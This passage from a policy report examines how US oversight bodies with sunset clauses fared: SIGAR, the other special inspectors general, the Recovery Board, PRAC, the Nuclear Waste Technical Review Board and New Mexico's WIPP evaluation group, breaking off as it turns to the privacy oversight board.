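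### The closure

Agencies carried out 1,085, or 73%, of SIGAR's nearly 1,500 recommendations. By September 2025 only five were still open, all from audits of contractors' bills, and SIGAR passed these to the inspectors general of the agencies concerned. It must therefore have closed about 400 others without getting what it asked for. SIGAR warned an agency once a recommendation had gone unresolved for two years, and closed the recommendation as unimplemented if nothing changed within 90 days. USAID carried out 86% of SIGAR's recommendations, the State Department 74%, and the Pentagon, which handled most of the money, 59%.

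No one took over the Pentagon's unreconciled accounts. SIGAR could only suggest that Congress "may wish to pursue the matter further". This was predictable, because the law that set the closing date came 18 months after the Pentagon's inspector general had exposed the problem. Congress could have made the closure depend on a final reconciliation, or assigned the job to a named successor.

The statute allowed SIGAR to hire people outside normal civil service rules, but those appointments could not outlast the office. SIGAR's investigations branch had already shrunk from 61 people in 2014 to 31 after the collapse. Before closing, SIGAR recorded interviews with current and former staff for an oral history. The Modern War Institute at West Point, which now hosts the final report and the interviews, says SIGAR's website is no longer active. SIGAR's other reports remain useful, but no agency is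 left to explain or correct them.

### Iraq, the banks and the pandemic

Congress has created three other special inspectors general for large spending programmes.

| Office | Years | What ended it | Money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq reconstruction | 2004–2013 | Unspent money below a threshold | About $60 billion |
| Bank rescue | 2008–2024 | The government no longer held rescue assets | Up to $700 billion |
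| Afghanistan reconstruction | 2008–2026 | A threshold, later replaced by a date | $148 billion |
| Pandemic recovery | 2020–2025 | Five years after the law | Up to $500 billion |

The Iraq office, SIGIR, is the clearest case of an end date nearly closing a watchdog. By October 2006, Congress had changed its closing date several times, and a defence bill awaiting the president's signature set it at October 1, 2007. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *359 Days Of Iraq Reconstruction Oversight To Go?* that agencies had not yet acted on many of SIGIR's recommendations. Press coverage followed, and within about two months Congress had extended the office's term through the *Iraq Reconstruction Accountability Act of 2006*.

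The 2008 law that created SIGAR also gave the Iraq office, SIGIR, the $250 million threshold and the 180-day closing period, according to the text reproduced on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting. The law let SIGIR audit all Iraq reconstruction money, regardless of the year Congress appropriated it, according to SIGIR's old website, archived by the University of North Texas library. Before closing in 2013, SIGIR estimated that the United States had wasted at least $8 billion in Iraq, and its investigations had led to more than 80 convictions.

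The bank rescue office, known as SIGTARP, lasted for nearly 16 years because it could not close while the government still held assets from the rescue. This gave it time to investigate complicated financial frauds, which can take a decade. It credited itself with recovering more than $11 billion, much of it through settlements that it and prosecutors reached with large banks. Some of that money would presumably have been recovered without SIGTARP.

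The pandemic recovery office did much less. It oversaw Treasury loans and investments in companies, while a separate committee of inspectors general watched pandemic spending as a whole. In 2021, the Justice Department's legal office agreed with the Treasury that the new inspector general's authority excluded several large programmes. The five-year sunset was also too short for the loans. Many of the loans to medium-sized businesses ran for five years from late 2020, with 70% of the principal due in the final year. The office closed in March 2025, months before most of those final payments were due and the largest defaults were likely to appear.

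SIGTARP's sunset depended on how long the assets remained outstanding, while the pandemic office's end date was counted from the enactment of the statute that created it. Government loans carry risk until they are repaid, and an end date chosen in advance can easily fall before then.

### A permanent inspector general for wars

The Commission on Wartime Contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan, a temporary body, estimated in August 2011 that waste and fraud had consumed $31 billion to $60 billion of contract spending in the two wars. It recommended a permanent inspector general for overseas operations, with a small staff that could expand when a new conflict began. The commission closed a month later, so it could not campaign for the idea.

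The argument for ending such offices is that they eventually have little left to audit. Only about 2% of the money for Afghan reconstruction arrived after September 2021, and the departments' own inspectors general could audit that. A special office in that position has an incentive to look for new work, and its staff would do more good elsewhere. The sunset also forces the office to write a final account. SIGAR's statute required a last audit report before the office closed, which standing inspectors general rarely have to produce for a whole programme.

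But the Afghan record suggests that temporary offices have more trouble starting than ending. Spending was heaviest in fiscal years 2009 to 2012, when Congress appropriated $58 billion, or 39% of the total, and SIGAR was still recovering from its weak start. It began auditing contractors' bills only in 2012, and its investigations branch did not reach full strength until 2014. A permanent office could have sent experienced auditors in 2002, before the United States had committed to hundreds of buildings and a payroll system that paid nonexistent soldiers.

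A standing office might spend years between wars with little to do, and Congress could let its budget shrink. Its head could also have been among the inspectors general dismissed in January 2025.

Congress chose a cheaper arrangement in the defence act for fiscal 2013. When an overseas military operation lasts more than 60 days, the act requires one of the inspectors general for the Pentagon, the State Department or USAID to lead joint oversight with the other two. That oversight ends when annual spending on the operation falls below $100 million. Auditors can so start early, and their offices remain to follow up afterwards. But the lead inspector general cannot order the other two to investigate, and by mid-February 2025 the president had dismissed all three.

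## The Recovery Board and the pandemic oversight committee

Congress has twice set up a board of existing inspectors general, who share analysts and data, to oversee economic relief money. It created the first in 2009, let it expire in 2015, and created the second in 2020, when far more money was about to go out. Comparing the two therefore comes close to a before-and-after test of what is lost when such a board expires. Both boards could subpoena documents and testimony. They could recommend that agencies tighten their controls, but could not block payments.

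### Searching for risky recipients

In February 2009, Congress passed an economic stimulus law that created the Recovery Accountability and Transparency Board and set its end date at September 30, 2013. The stimulus grew to $840 billion, according to the board's *Report to Congress*. In October 2009, the board opened the Recovery Operations Center, where analysts searched government records, commercial databases and news reports for signs that a recipient of federal money was risky.

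The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the centre just before it closed. GAO's *Federal Spending Accountability* (2015) describes a search that began when an agency asked about a company that owed the government money. The analysts found that the company had received a $6.4 million stimulus award, although it was not in the government's register of contractors. A news article identified it as a joint venture between one individual and a second company, four of whose employees had been indicted for fraud in 2006. That individual was the registered agent for 42 companies. Fifteen used the individual's home address in Florida, and the other 27 shared the first company's address in Gary, Indiana, which was a vacant lot.

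Congress widened the board's remit to other federal spending in 2011. After Hurricane Sandy, it added disaster relief and moved the end date to September 30, 2015. More than 50 agencies and inspectors general asked the centre for help after January 2012, and over two fiscal years it researched about 1.7 million people and organisations connected with $36.4 billion in federal funds. The inspector general for homeland security, for instance, sent it the names of 104 contractors hired to clear storm debris, whose contracts were worth $329 million in total. Two of the companies had won contracts despite filing for bankruptcy and having more than $1 million in federal tax liens. The findings contributed to three criminal investigations.

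In most of the cases GAO describes, the recipient already had the award, and the centre's analysts were helping investigators decide whom to pursue. In principle, the centre could have flagged such companies before they got any money.

### Why the Treasury refused the centre

In 2014, Congress allowed the Treasury to take over the centre but did not require it to. The board gave the Treasury a transition plan that May. A year later, Treasury officials told GAO that a transfer would not be worth the cost, and that they could not simply move most of what made the centre useful:

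- The servers were ageing and depended on software contracts that the Treasury could not inherit. The board had extended those contracts without competition when Congress renewed it in 2013, so the Treasury would have to invite new bids.
- Federal rules did not allow the Treasury to take on the staff directly. Some were contractors or had fixed-term appointments, and they would have to compete for new jobs.
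- Agencies had agreed to share data with the board, so the Treasury would have to negotiate its own agreements.
- The board had law enforcement powers that let the centre store evidence for grand juries. Congress had not given those powers to the Treasury.

Some of these problems came from the board's temporary status. Special hiring rules had helped it recruit experts quickly, but on terms that left few staff for another agency to take over.

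The Treasury also argued that its Do Not Pay service already met agencies' needs. Do Not Pay compares up to $2.5 trillion of payments a year with lists of people and companies that should not receive them. It can catch a banned contractor who applies under the same name. GAO pointed out that the centre did different work, such as finding that apparently separate applicants were working together.

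Some large inspector general offices told GAO that they would build their own tools. Officials from smaller offices said they could not afford to, and some expected their investigators to spend much longer finding the same links. The centre could have moved to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates the inspectors general. CIGIE had estimated in 2013 that running the centre would cost about $10 million a year, a figure GAO did not check. That was more than CIGIE's operating budget of about $6.5 million for fiscal 2016, but a small fraction of the $124.7 billion that agencies were estimated to have paid improperly in fiscal 2014.

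In July 2015, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the two responsible committees told the Treasury secretary in a letter that they wanted to preserve the centre's capabilities. In September, GAO suggested that Congress ask CIGIE for a legislative proposal. Congress didn't act, and the board closed about two weeks later. By March 2019, GAO had concluded that there was "little, if anything, left to preserve".

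### Starting again during the pandemic

The CARES Act of March 2020, a $2.2 trillion relief law, created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) within the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). PRAC's members are inspectors general, and CIGIE's chair chooses PRAC's chair. PRAC can subpoena documents and compel people outside the federal government to testify. Its original end date was September 30, 2025.

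Glenn Fine, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, was the first chair of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (2020), which announced additional members on April 1. Within a week of that announcement, President Trump replaced Fine at the Pentagon, which disqualified him from chairing the committee. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, took over as chair, and the committee kept working.

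Relief money went out faster than PRAC could prepare to track it. The Paycheck Protection Program, which made forgivable loans to small employers, used up its first $349 billion in 13 days in April 2020 and had approved about $525 billion in loans by August. PRAC opened its own data centre, the Pandemic Analytics Center of Excellence, only in 2021. It could copy the Recovery Board's methods, but it had to hire analysts, buy software and negotiate data agreements from scratch. Representative James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, said in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that PRAC had built its system "on the fly" while agencies were already spending the money.

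The system treats each phone number, bank account, address and tax number as a point in a network, and links the points that appear together on an application. If 30 applicants with different names share one bank account, analysts can see the cluster at once, while an official reading one application at a time would miss it. *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (Dieffenbach, 2026), presented to Congress by PRAC's executive director, describes a real case in which over 100 applicants in 24 states filed more than 450 applications connected to $2.6 million in loans.

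PRAC has 28 federal employees and some contractors, and spends about $18.5 million a year. Dieffenbach credits it with helping to recover more than $500 million and supporting over 1,200 investigations. About half of the recovered money seems to come from one project, in which PRAC helped an inspector general choose which applications for pension plan bailouts to review. The recoveries are well above PRAC's costs, but they are only about an eighth of 1% of the nearly $400 billion in fraud and improper payments that inspectors general estimated for the main pandemic loan and unemployment programmes. Other agencies have recovered more, but preventing improper payments is far more effective than trying to recover them later.

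### The $79 billion estimate

In June 2025, three months before its end date, PRAC estimated how much fraud earlier screening could have prevented. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Fraud Prevention Alert* explains the method:

1. PRAC took 67.5 million funded applications to the Paycheck Protection Program, a disaster loan programme and pandemic unemployment insurance, and drew a random sample of 662,000 identity records.
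2. It sent the Social Security Administration the Social Security number, name and, where available, date of birth in each record. The agency reported only whether these details matched its own records, which took less than a week.
3. The check failed for 23,854 records, or 3.6%. Most of these had a real number with the wrong name. About 2,100 had numbers that the agency had never issued.
4. To scale up the result, PRAC drew new samples from the checked records over and over, allowing repeats, and calculated the totals each time. Statisticians call this method bootstrapping.

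PRAC estimated that applicants using more than 1.4 million questionable Social Security numbers had received between $79.41 billion and $79.54 billion. This range is misleadingly narrow because it covers only sampling error. The greater uncertainty is how many of the mismatches between names and numbers were fraud. Some came from nicknames, misspellings, or first and last names in the wrong order, and PRAC could not estimate how many because the Social Security Administration keeps its matching rules secret.

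Other gaps make the estimate too low. About 87% of the sampled Paycheck Protection records had no date of birth, so a thief with a real name and number would have passed. PRAC also left out 11,514 records of people who had died, because it did not yet know whether they were alive at the time of the applications. The text attributes $55.8 billion to disaster loans, while the chart appears to attribute it to the Paycheck Protection Program. The chart is more plausible, since that programme was larger and 5.3% of its sampled records failed, compared with 3.1% for disaster loans.

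It is less certain that the Recovery Board's centre would have prevented these losses. CIGIE estimated that keeping it open from October 2015 to March 2020 would have cost about $45 million. Stopping about one dollar in every 1,750 of the $79 billion would have covered that cost. But the centre answered requests from investigators, and it would have needed new systems to screen millions of applications before payment.

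Agencies also have to act on a warning. Do Not Pay was running in 2020, yet reports listed by the Congressional Research Service (2025) show that inspectors general later found pandemic loan applicants on its lists. A surviving centre would probably have helped most by having analysts and data agreements ready in the first weeks. These agreements are slow to negotiate, and the Treasury still lacks some. In January 2026, Treasury official Renata Miskell told lawmakers that her department wanted to be able to check taxpayer and Social Security numbers before making payments, according to Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026).

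PRAC has since built an automated screening tool, which was a proof of concept when Dieffenbach testified in January 2026. It can review about 20,000 applications a second, fast enough to check all 119 million pandemic applications in PRAC's files in under two hours. The tool checks for unusual applications, patterns from known fraud cases, and simple errors such as invalid tax numbers. It then reports to the agency and its inspector general whether an application looks clean, contains irregularities or resembles a fraud scheme, but the agency still decides whether to pay.

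### The second deadline

PRAC planned for its expiry much earlier than the Recovery Board had. In a 2021 news report that GovForum reposted, former deputy director Linda Miller said PRAC intended to hand its data centre to CIGIE. But CIGIE would need money to run it, which only Congress could provide. GAO advised Congress in 2022 to create a permanent analytics centre, and in 2024 it estimated that keeping PRAC's centre could bring in $1 billion or more a year, according to MeriTalk's *PRAC Calls on Congress for Permanence Amid PACE Success*.

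An approaching end date should make it harder to recruit staff and sign data agreements, but there is little direct evidence that it did so here. PRAC's data platform still drew on more than 130 data-sharing agreements in July 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Fraud-fighting oversight committee gets a life extension in Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025). The deadline more clearly affected what PRAC's leaders talked about. Horowitz asked for renewal in successive reports to Congress, with nine months left and then with three. After Congress renewed PRAC, the committee issued a strategic plan running to 2030.

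PRAC's original closing date was also too early for the criminal cases. In 2022, Congress gave prosecutors ten years to bring charges for fraud in the two main loan programmes, so the committee would have closed about halfway through that period. Dieffenbach has asked for the same ten-year limit to apply to all pandemic fraud.

In July 2025, Congress extended PRAC through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law. The Act moved PRAC's end date to September 30, 2034, provided $88 million, and let it oversee programmes funded by the new law. The Senate passed the Act under special budget rules that required only a simple majority instead of 60 votes. PRAC's extension was attached to another bill, as happened with the Civil Rights Commission in its early years.

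PRAC's later expiry date did not protect the funding of CIGIE, the council it belongs to. In autumn 2025, the Trump administration blocked that funding for more than a month, and websites with thousands of audit reports went offline. PRAC already had money that Congress intended to last several years, but Dieffenbach asked for a law to make such funds available automatically.

### The plan to move PRAC into the Treasury

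In April 2026, U.S. Representative Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced the *Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act* (H.R. 8312). The bill would close PRAC on December 31, 2028 and give its work to a new inspector general with no end date.

| | Recovery Board | PRAC | Proposed inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 2009–2015 | 2020–2034 under current law | Permanent, from December 31, 2028 |
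| Leadership | Board of inspectors general | Committee of inspectors general | One person, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate |
| Location | Separate board | CIGIE | Treasury |
| Subpoenas | Documents and testimony | Documents and testimony | Documents |

The bill addresses the problems that prevented the transfer in 2015. It lists data agreements, contracts, records and staff among the assets that would move, and employees would keep substantially the same terms of employment. But it would repeal the part of the CARES Act that lets PRAC compel testimony. The permanent office that replaced PRAC would have only the standard powers of an inspector general.

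The bill would require federal agencies to give the new inspector general information "to the extent practicable and not in contravention of any existing law". SIGAR's statute had a similar clause. An agency could reply that extracting the data would take too much work, or that a privacy law forbade sharing it. The bill weakens the privacy objection by classifying the office's work as law enforcement, which makes it easier for agencies to share personal records. If an agency still refused unreasonably, the inspector general would have to tell Congress immediately. The office would also have the general right to see agency records that other inspectors general have, and the bill extends that right beyond the Treasury. An agency that wanted to refuse would presumably rely on the weaker "to the extent practicable" clause.

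Under the bill, the head of the agency would have to fix any problem the inspector general identified or certify to Congress that no action was "necessary, feasible, or appropriate". The bill sets no deadline for either response, whereas the 2009 stimulus law gave agencies 30 days to say whether they agreed with the Recovery Board's recommendations.

The inspector general could not stop a payment. A companion bill that the House debated on the same day, H.R. 8464, would require agencies to pause payments with an elevated risk of fraud. Agency heads and the Treasury secretary would make those decisions.

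The funding looks small for a new office that would oversee pandemic relief, several other large spending laws and many federal awards of $50,000 or more. The bill authorises $10 million a year, a little over half of what PRAC spends now, and only from fiscal 2035. Until then, the office could use whatever PRAC had left. At PRAC's current rate of spending, the $88 million from 2025 would last until about 2030, so the office might run short unless it had other funds or Congress added more.

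Most House Democrats objected to placing the new inspector general in the Treasury. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that PRAC works well because inspectors general from many agencies run it, and because it is independent of the White House and every department and is not part of the payment system. The Treasury makes most federal payments, so the new inspector general would have to examine the payments of his or her own department. Walkinshaw proposed an amendment to make PRAC permanent within CIGIE instead, but the Republican majority did not allow a vote on it. He also saw the move to the Treasury as a way to weaken the case for funding CIGIE, which investigates inspectors general accused of wrongdoing.

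Supporters could reply that inspectors general normally sit inside the departments they audit. The new one would also belong to CIGIE and have an advisory committee of at least six other inspectors general. The greater risk seems to be relying on one person. PRAC survived the loss of Fine in 2020 because its other members could carry on, but a president who dismissed the new inspector general could choose an acting replacement. The committee is also vulnerable, since the president can dismiss its members from their own inspector general posts. Trump has replaced many of the inspectors general he fired with people who had worked in his administrations.

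The House passed the bill in June 2026 by 240 votes to 181, with 28 Democrats in favour, according to Government Executive's *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (2026). Opponents cited a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, that the Treasury's wider data collection would in effect create "a master database on all Americans". The Senate received the bill on June 11, according to BillTrack50, and Modern Action still listed that as the latest step in late July. If the Senate does nothing, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) will continue until 2034, so senators who dislike the Treasury plan can block it without closing the data centre.

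### Whether the deadlines improved the design

A defender of sunset clauses could argue that the deadlines made Congress improve these bodies. The 2013 renewal added disaster relief to the Recovery Board's work, and the 2025 renewal gave PRAC new programmes to oversee. A permanent board created in 2009 might have kept its old servers and a mandate that no longer matched where the money was going.

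The timing only partly supports this. Congress made the largest change to the Recovery Board's remit in 2011, nearly two years before the board was due to expire. H.R. 8312, the most thorough redesign, came when PRAC had more than eight years left. But Sessions's subcommittee had been holding hearings on fraud prevention before the 2025 deadline, so the deadline may have helped put PRAC's future on its agenda.

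In 2015 and 2025, Congress had to decide whether to keep a shared data centre for inspectors general. Both times, members of both parties supported the centre and GAO had recommended keeping its capabilities. Congress let the first centre close after the stimulus, which had produced no fraud scandal on the scale of the pandemic's. It renewed the second after pandemic losses that may have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. The deadlines forced a decision each time, but the size of the most recent losses probably did more to determine the result. Recent losses are a poor basis for this decision because the centre's main value is being ready before the next emergency.

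## The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board

Spent fuel from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. In December 1987, Congress picked Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site the Energy Department would study for a permanent underground repository. The same law created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board to check the department's science. The board can demand records from the department and its contractors, but it cannot issue subpoenas, stop work or withhold money. It must close within a year after the first waste goes into a repository. At the time, the department hoped to open one in 2003. None has opened, so the board still exists.

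### Scientists who can ask for drafts

The board has 11 seats, which the president fills from a list drawn up by the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the government. For the first appointments, U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* required at least 22 nominees. Nominees must have distinguished records in science or engineering and cannot work for the department, its national laboratories or its waste contractors. Members serve four-year terms. Since 1995 they have been allowed to stay after their terms end until a successor arrives, so a president cannot empty the board simply by delaying appointments.

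The U.S. Code's *Investigatory powers* (2020) states that "the Secretary (or any contractor of the Secretary) shall provide" the records the board needs for its inquiries. This duty is "subject to existing law" and covers drafts and work in progress. Without access to drafts, the board might not see a study until it was final, when the department could already have settled on a design that relied on it. The statute sets no penalty for refusing, but the board could complain to Congress, to which it reports its findings at least twice a year.

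Under U.S. Code's *Functions*, the board evaluates the "technical and scientific validity" of the department's work, including its study of the site and its plans for packaging and transport. The board does not decide whether to build anything. In January 2002, it called the evidence supporting Yucca Mountain "weak to moderate", as Hauter (2003) recalled in *Evidence Mounts That Yucca Mountain Dump Is Flawed*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen. President George W. Bush approved the site the next month, and Congress overrode Nevada's objection that summer.

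### The corrosion warning of 2003

The department planned to seal the waste in large metal packages and leave them in tunnels about 300 metres below the surface. Each package had an inner shell of stainless steel and an outer shell of Alloy 22, a nickel-based metal that resists corrosion. Radioactive decay would heat the packages. Designers could have kept them cooler by spacing them further apart or ventilating the tunnels for longer, but the department chose a hot design. The metal surfaces would peak at 160–180°C a few decades after the repository closed, and the tunnels would stay above the boiling point of water for about 1,000 years. Officials argued that the heat would help by driving moisture away from the packages for at least 1,000 years, the Las Vegas Sun reported in May 2003.

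The board thought the packages could get wet anyway. Some salts absorb water vapour from the air until they dissolve, a process called deliquescence, and the resulting brine can stay liquid well above 100°C. Dust containing calcium chloride might settle on a package while the tunnels were open, then absorb moisture after they closed. If the brine got into a crevice, such as a gap beside a weld, it could use up the oxygen that maintains the metal's protective film. The brine would then turn acidic and corrode the metal.

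Much of the evidence came from the department itself. A scientist at one of its laboratories had shown the board results for Alloy 22 in calcium chloride brine. The board took them to mean that corrosion was virtually certain to start at about 140°C, or about 150°C if the brine also contained nitrate, which helps protect the metal. Tests by a research centre working for the nuclear regulator showed that welded metal was more vulnerable. On October 21, 2003, all ten members signed a letter, reprinted in the board's *NWTRB 2003 Report to The U.S. Congress and The Secretary of Energy*. They believed that the high temperatures "will result in perforation of the waste packages", with a possible release of radioactive material. They urged the department to re-examine the design, and said that perforation was unlikely below 95°C.

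Margaret Chu, who ran the department's waste programme, replied within a week. According to the Las Vegas Sun, she said the board's results depended on "extreme and unlikely environmental conditions" and did not support such definite conclusions. She also complained that the letter had come out before its supporting report. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2003) published that report in November. It rejected the experiments the department was relying on, partly because the metal samples had no crevices and the tests covered only narrow ranges of temperature and humidity.

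In May 2004, the board held a two-day meeting with the department, the regulator, the electricity industry's research institute and the state of Nevada. The department had done new studies in response to the warning, and its scientists argued that the dust in the tunnels would contain hardly any calcium chloride and that any traces would soon change into forms that do not absorb water. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2004) accepted this in July and concluded that the corrosion it had predicted was unlikely. It also pointed out that the department's contractors had spent several years testing metal in brines that the mountain's chemistry ruled out; nobody had made sure that the geochemists and the corrosion engineers were working on the same problem.

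The president's changes to the board's membership do not appear to explain its reversal. Three of the ten original members had resigned by the time of the July letter, but the seven new members did not join until September, six weeks after the reversal. David Duquette, who signed it for the board, was one of the original ten.

The new members also kept pressing the department. The department's studies had revealed a different risk, from mixtures of sodium and potassium salts that were likely to be in the dust and could form brines at up to about 200°C. The department excluded this kind of corrosion from its safety model. In a letter to the department, Garrick (2007), the board's new chairman, called it "puzzling" that the model included corrosion from dripping water but not from damp dust. Experiments presented at a board workshop had conflicted, with one set finding localised corrosion at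 160°C and 220°C despite plenty of nitrate and another finding none between 150°C and 180°C. The board asked for proof that nitrate would protect the metal across the full temperature range.

When the department applied for a licence in 2008, it kept the hot design and continued to exclude this process from its model. The regulator's staff concluded in 2014 that the design would meet the safety rules after closure. By then, Congress had stopped funding the project.

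### What the advice changed

The board failed to get the department to lower the temperature, but its warning led to research that the department had not done. Part of the warning turned out to be wrong, and if the board had been able to halt the project, it might have forced a redesign based on unrepresentative tests. However, a cooler repository would have avoided both salt problems without anyone having to settle the chemistry, though it would have needed more tunnels or longer ventilation.

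The department accepted only some of the board's other advice from that period, according to the board's *Report to The U.S. Congress and The Secretary of Energy* for 2004. The board told the department that its estimates of very rare earthquakes were too pessimistic because they involved shaking that the board considered physically unrealistic. The department agreed to revise them, and its scientists began using undamaged rock more than 10 million years old to work out how strong past earthquakes could have been. The department also said it was using many of the board's comments on transport, but it refused to run large tests of water flow along the mountain's major faults before it applied for a licence.

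SIGAR could report that agencies had carried out 73% of its recommendations. A similar figure for the board would mean little, because so much of its advice was to study something further, and the department could claim to be doing that already. The board publishes the department's replies beside its own letters, which gives Congress a better basis for judging who had the stronger case. The board also publishes a yearly evaluation of its own performance, but this cannot show what the department would have done without the board.

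### Ending oversight when disposal begins

The U.S. Code section *Termination of Board* requires the board to close "not later than 1 year after" the Department of Energy begins disposing of high-level waste or spent fuel in a repository. The waste law defines disposal as placing this waste in a repository, and a repository as a deep facility licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so moving spent fuel to a surface storage site would not trigger the closure. This trigger is much easier to verify than SIGAR's, which depended on the Pentagon's accounts.

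The trigger has also protected the board from the project's delays. If Congress had chosen a fixed end date in 1987, set soon after the planned 2003 opening, the board would have needed a renewal in the middle of the corrosion dispute. Under the current law, the department cannot outlast the board by delaying the project.

The difficulty is that first disposal comes early in a repository's life. The dates below are approximate and count from when the first waste would have arrived at Yucca Mountain under the department's plans in the 2000s.

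| Event | Approximate year | What people could still change |
|---|---|---|
| First waste underground | 0 | Most of the operation |
| Last waste underground | 25 | Ventilation, retrieval, preparations for closure |
| Repository closed | 100 | Very little |
| Tunnels cool to boiling point | 1,100 | Nothing practical |

The department planned to work up to about 3,000 metric tons a year, so the board could have closed with less than 5% of the permitted 70,000 metric tons in place.

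There is a reasonable case for ending the board at that point. The department would already have chosen the site, the packages and the layout of the tunnels, the decisions that scientific advice can influence most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would also be in charge of licensing, with powers that the board has never had. The department needs the commission's permission to build a repository, to receive waste and to close the site. In August 2004, one of the commission's licensing panels found that the department had failed to put all its relevant documents on a shared database. Under the commission's rules, the department could not apply for a licence until six months after it had properly certified the collection. The board has no comparable way to penalise the department for refusing to provide information.

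But the regulator decides whether an application satisfies its rules, while the board assesses whether the underlying science is sound. In 2004 the department refused to test the faults, arguing that it already understood the groundwater well enough for a licence application. It put the tests into a programme of "performance confirmation", which would continue until the repository closed. The board would probably have been abolished before many of those results came in. It would also have seen only the start of the shipments, although Congress had told it to review transport. The regulator's rules require the waste to remain retrievable for 50 years after the first of it goes underground, so a mistake found by an independent reviewer during that time could still be corrected.

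The federal safety standard for Yucca Mountain covers one million years, and no oversight body can last as long as the risk. It is more practical to keep the body until its advice can no longer change much, which at Yucca Mountain would be around the time the repository closes. That could mean paying scientists for a century when few new questions come up in most years. Congress could instead shrink the board once disposal begins and have it meet every few years, or replace the automatic ending with a review clause.

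### New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group

The United States has one deep repository for nuclear waste, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. It takes clothing, tools and other material contaminated with plutonium from weapons work. It holds no spent fuel and has no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so its opening did not end the federal board. From 1978, the Environmental Evaluation Group, a small team of scientists, reviewed the project for New Mexico.

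The Energy Department paid for the group but did not choose its staff, set its topics or approve its reports in advance, according to the Southwest Research and Information Center, a New Mexico environmental organisation. The group published 90 technical reports. In *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, Neill and Chaturvedi, who both worked for the group, credit it with improving the project's data and modelling and with getting the repository moved to a more suitable area. They were judging their own employer, but the federal board cannot claim as large a change at Yucca Mountain.

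The group continued its work after the first waste arrived in March 1999. In *Ongoing Operational and Regulatory Issues at WIPP*, Silva, Channell and colleagues described issues that still needed attention, including how to check the contents of the waste and whether to accept a more radioactive kind. *Identification of Issues Relevant to the First Recertification of WIPP* (Allen, Silva and Channell, 2002) covered issues for the federal safety review that the plant must pass every five years. The group would not have done either piece of work if it had been required to close within a year of first disposal.

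The group had no expiry date, but it depended on funding from the department it reviewed. A 1981 agreement obliged the department to help New Mexico obtain the resources for a "meaningful independent review". In April 2004, the department threatened to cut the funding and accused the group of fiscal mismanagement, according to *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*. The Las Vegas Sun (2004) reported that the cuts would force the group to close by the end of the month. The department had applied for the plant's first recertification only weeks earlier. Nevada officials took the closure as a reason not to bargain with the department over benefits for accepting Yucca Mountain. The federal board is safer in this respect because Congress appropriates its money separately.

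In February 2014, a drum of waste burst underground at the New Mexico plant. Radioactive material reached the surface, more than 20 workers received small internal doses, and the plant stopped taking waste for about three years. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter, which reacted together.

It is plausible, but not certain, that the group would have helped prevent the accident had it not been lost ten years earlier. It had studied the checks on what goes into waste containers, and the department's own investigators found that federal oversight of the plant had been weak. But the mistake that caused the drum to fail happened at another site, and the group would have had to notice a change in packing material there. Other outsiders were also still watching the plant. The Environmental Protection Agency and the state regulated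 it, and a New Mexico State University centre measured radiation nearby, independently of the department, as New Mexico Tech's *WIPP Site Incident Independent Review (WSIIR) Resources* notes. Such monitoring can detect a leak, but it does not replace a reviewer who looks for faults in the plans beforehand.

### One member left

In January 2025, the Trump administration asked every member of the board except its chairman, Peter Swift, to resign, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign* (2025). In March, while still waiting to learn its members' status, the board published a report urging the Department of Energy and Congress to move ahead with a permanent repository. The administration later dismissed seven of the eight members, as the society reported in *Trump expels all but one member of nuclear waste oversight board*. The other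 three of the board's 11 seats were already vacant. The law sets the length of members' terms but does not limit the president's power to remove them.

Swift could still demand records, because the statute lets the chairman do so alone. But one person cannot provide expertise in metals, groundwater, earthquakes and transport, and the corrosion dispute required most of these at once. Money was a smaller problem, since the board had cost about $4 million a year and cutting it would save almost nothing. The Department of Energy says its programme for managing the nuclear waste fund, which also guards the unused Yucca Mountain site, received $12.04 million in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026.

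The board may soon have much more to review. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the administration wanted Congress to let the department work with willing states instead of relying on Yucca Mountain alone. The next day, *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States in New US Plan* (Natter, 2026) reported non-binding agreements for Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana, Idaho and Oklahoma to host nuclear campuses that include waste sites. The country has almost 100,000 metric tons of spent fuel to place.

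If the campuses only store waste, they will not bring the board's closing date any closer. If several of them become repositories, the opening of the first would end the board while the department was still studying the others, because the termination clause refers to disposal in "a repository". Congress wrote that clause with only one site in mind, and would have to amend it in any new waste law if it wanted the board to assess them all.

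## The privacy oversight board and Section 702

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has no end date, unlike the nuclear waste board, which must close soon after the first waste goes underground. Instead, Section 702, one of the main surveillance powers the PCLOB reviews, expires every few years unless Congress renews it. The PCLOB can see agencies' classified records, but it has to ask the Attorney General for subpoenas and has no say over any agency's funds.

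### The board's powers

Congress first created the board in 2004, on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, and placed it inside the Executive Office of the President. The president could dismiss its members at any time, and one resigned in 2007 after White House staff edited the board's report to Congress. A law passed that summer made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. It has five seats, of which one party can hold no more than three. The president nominates members for six-year terms, subject to Senate approval.

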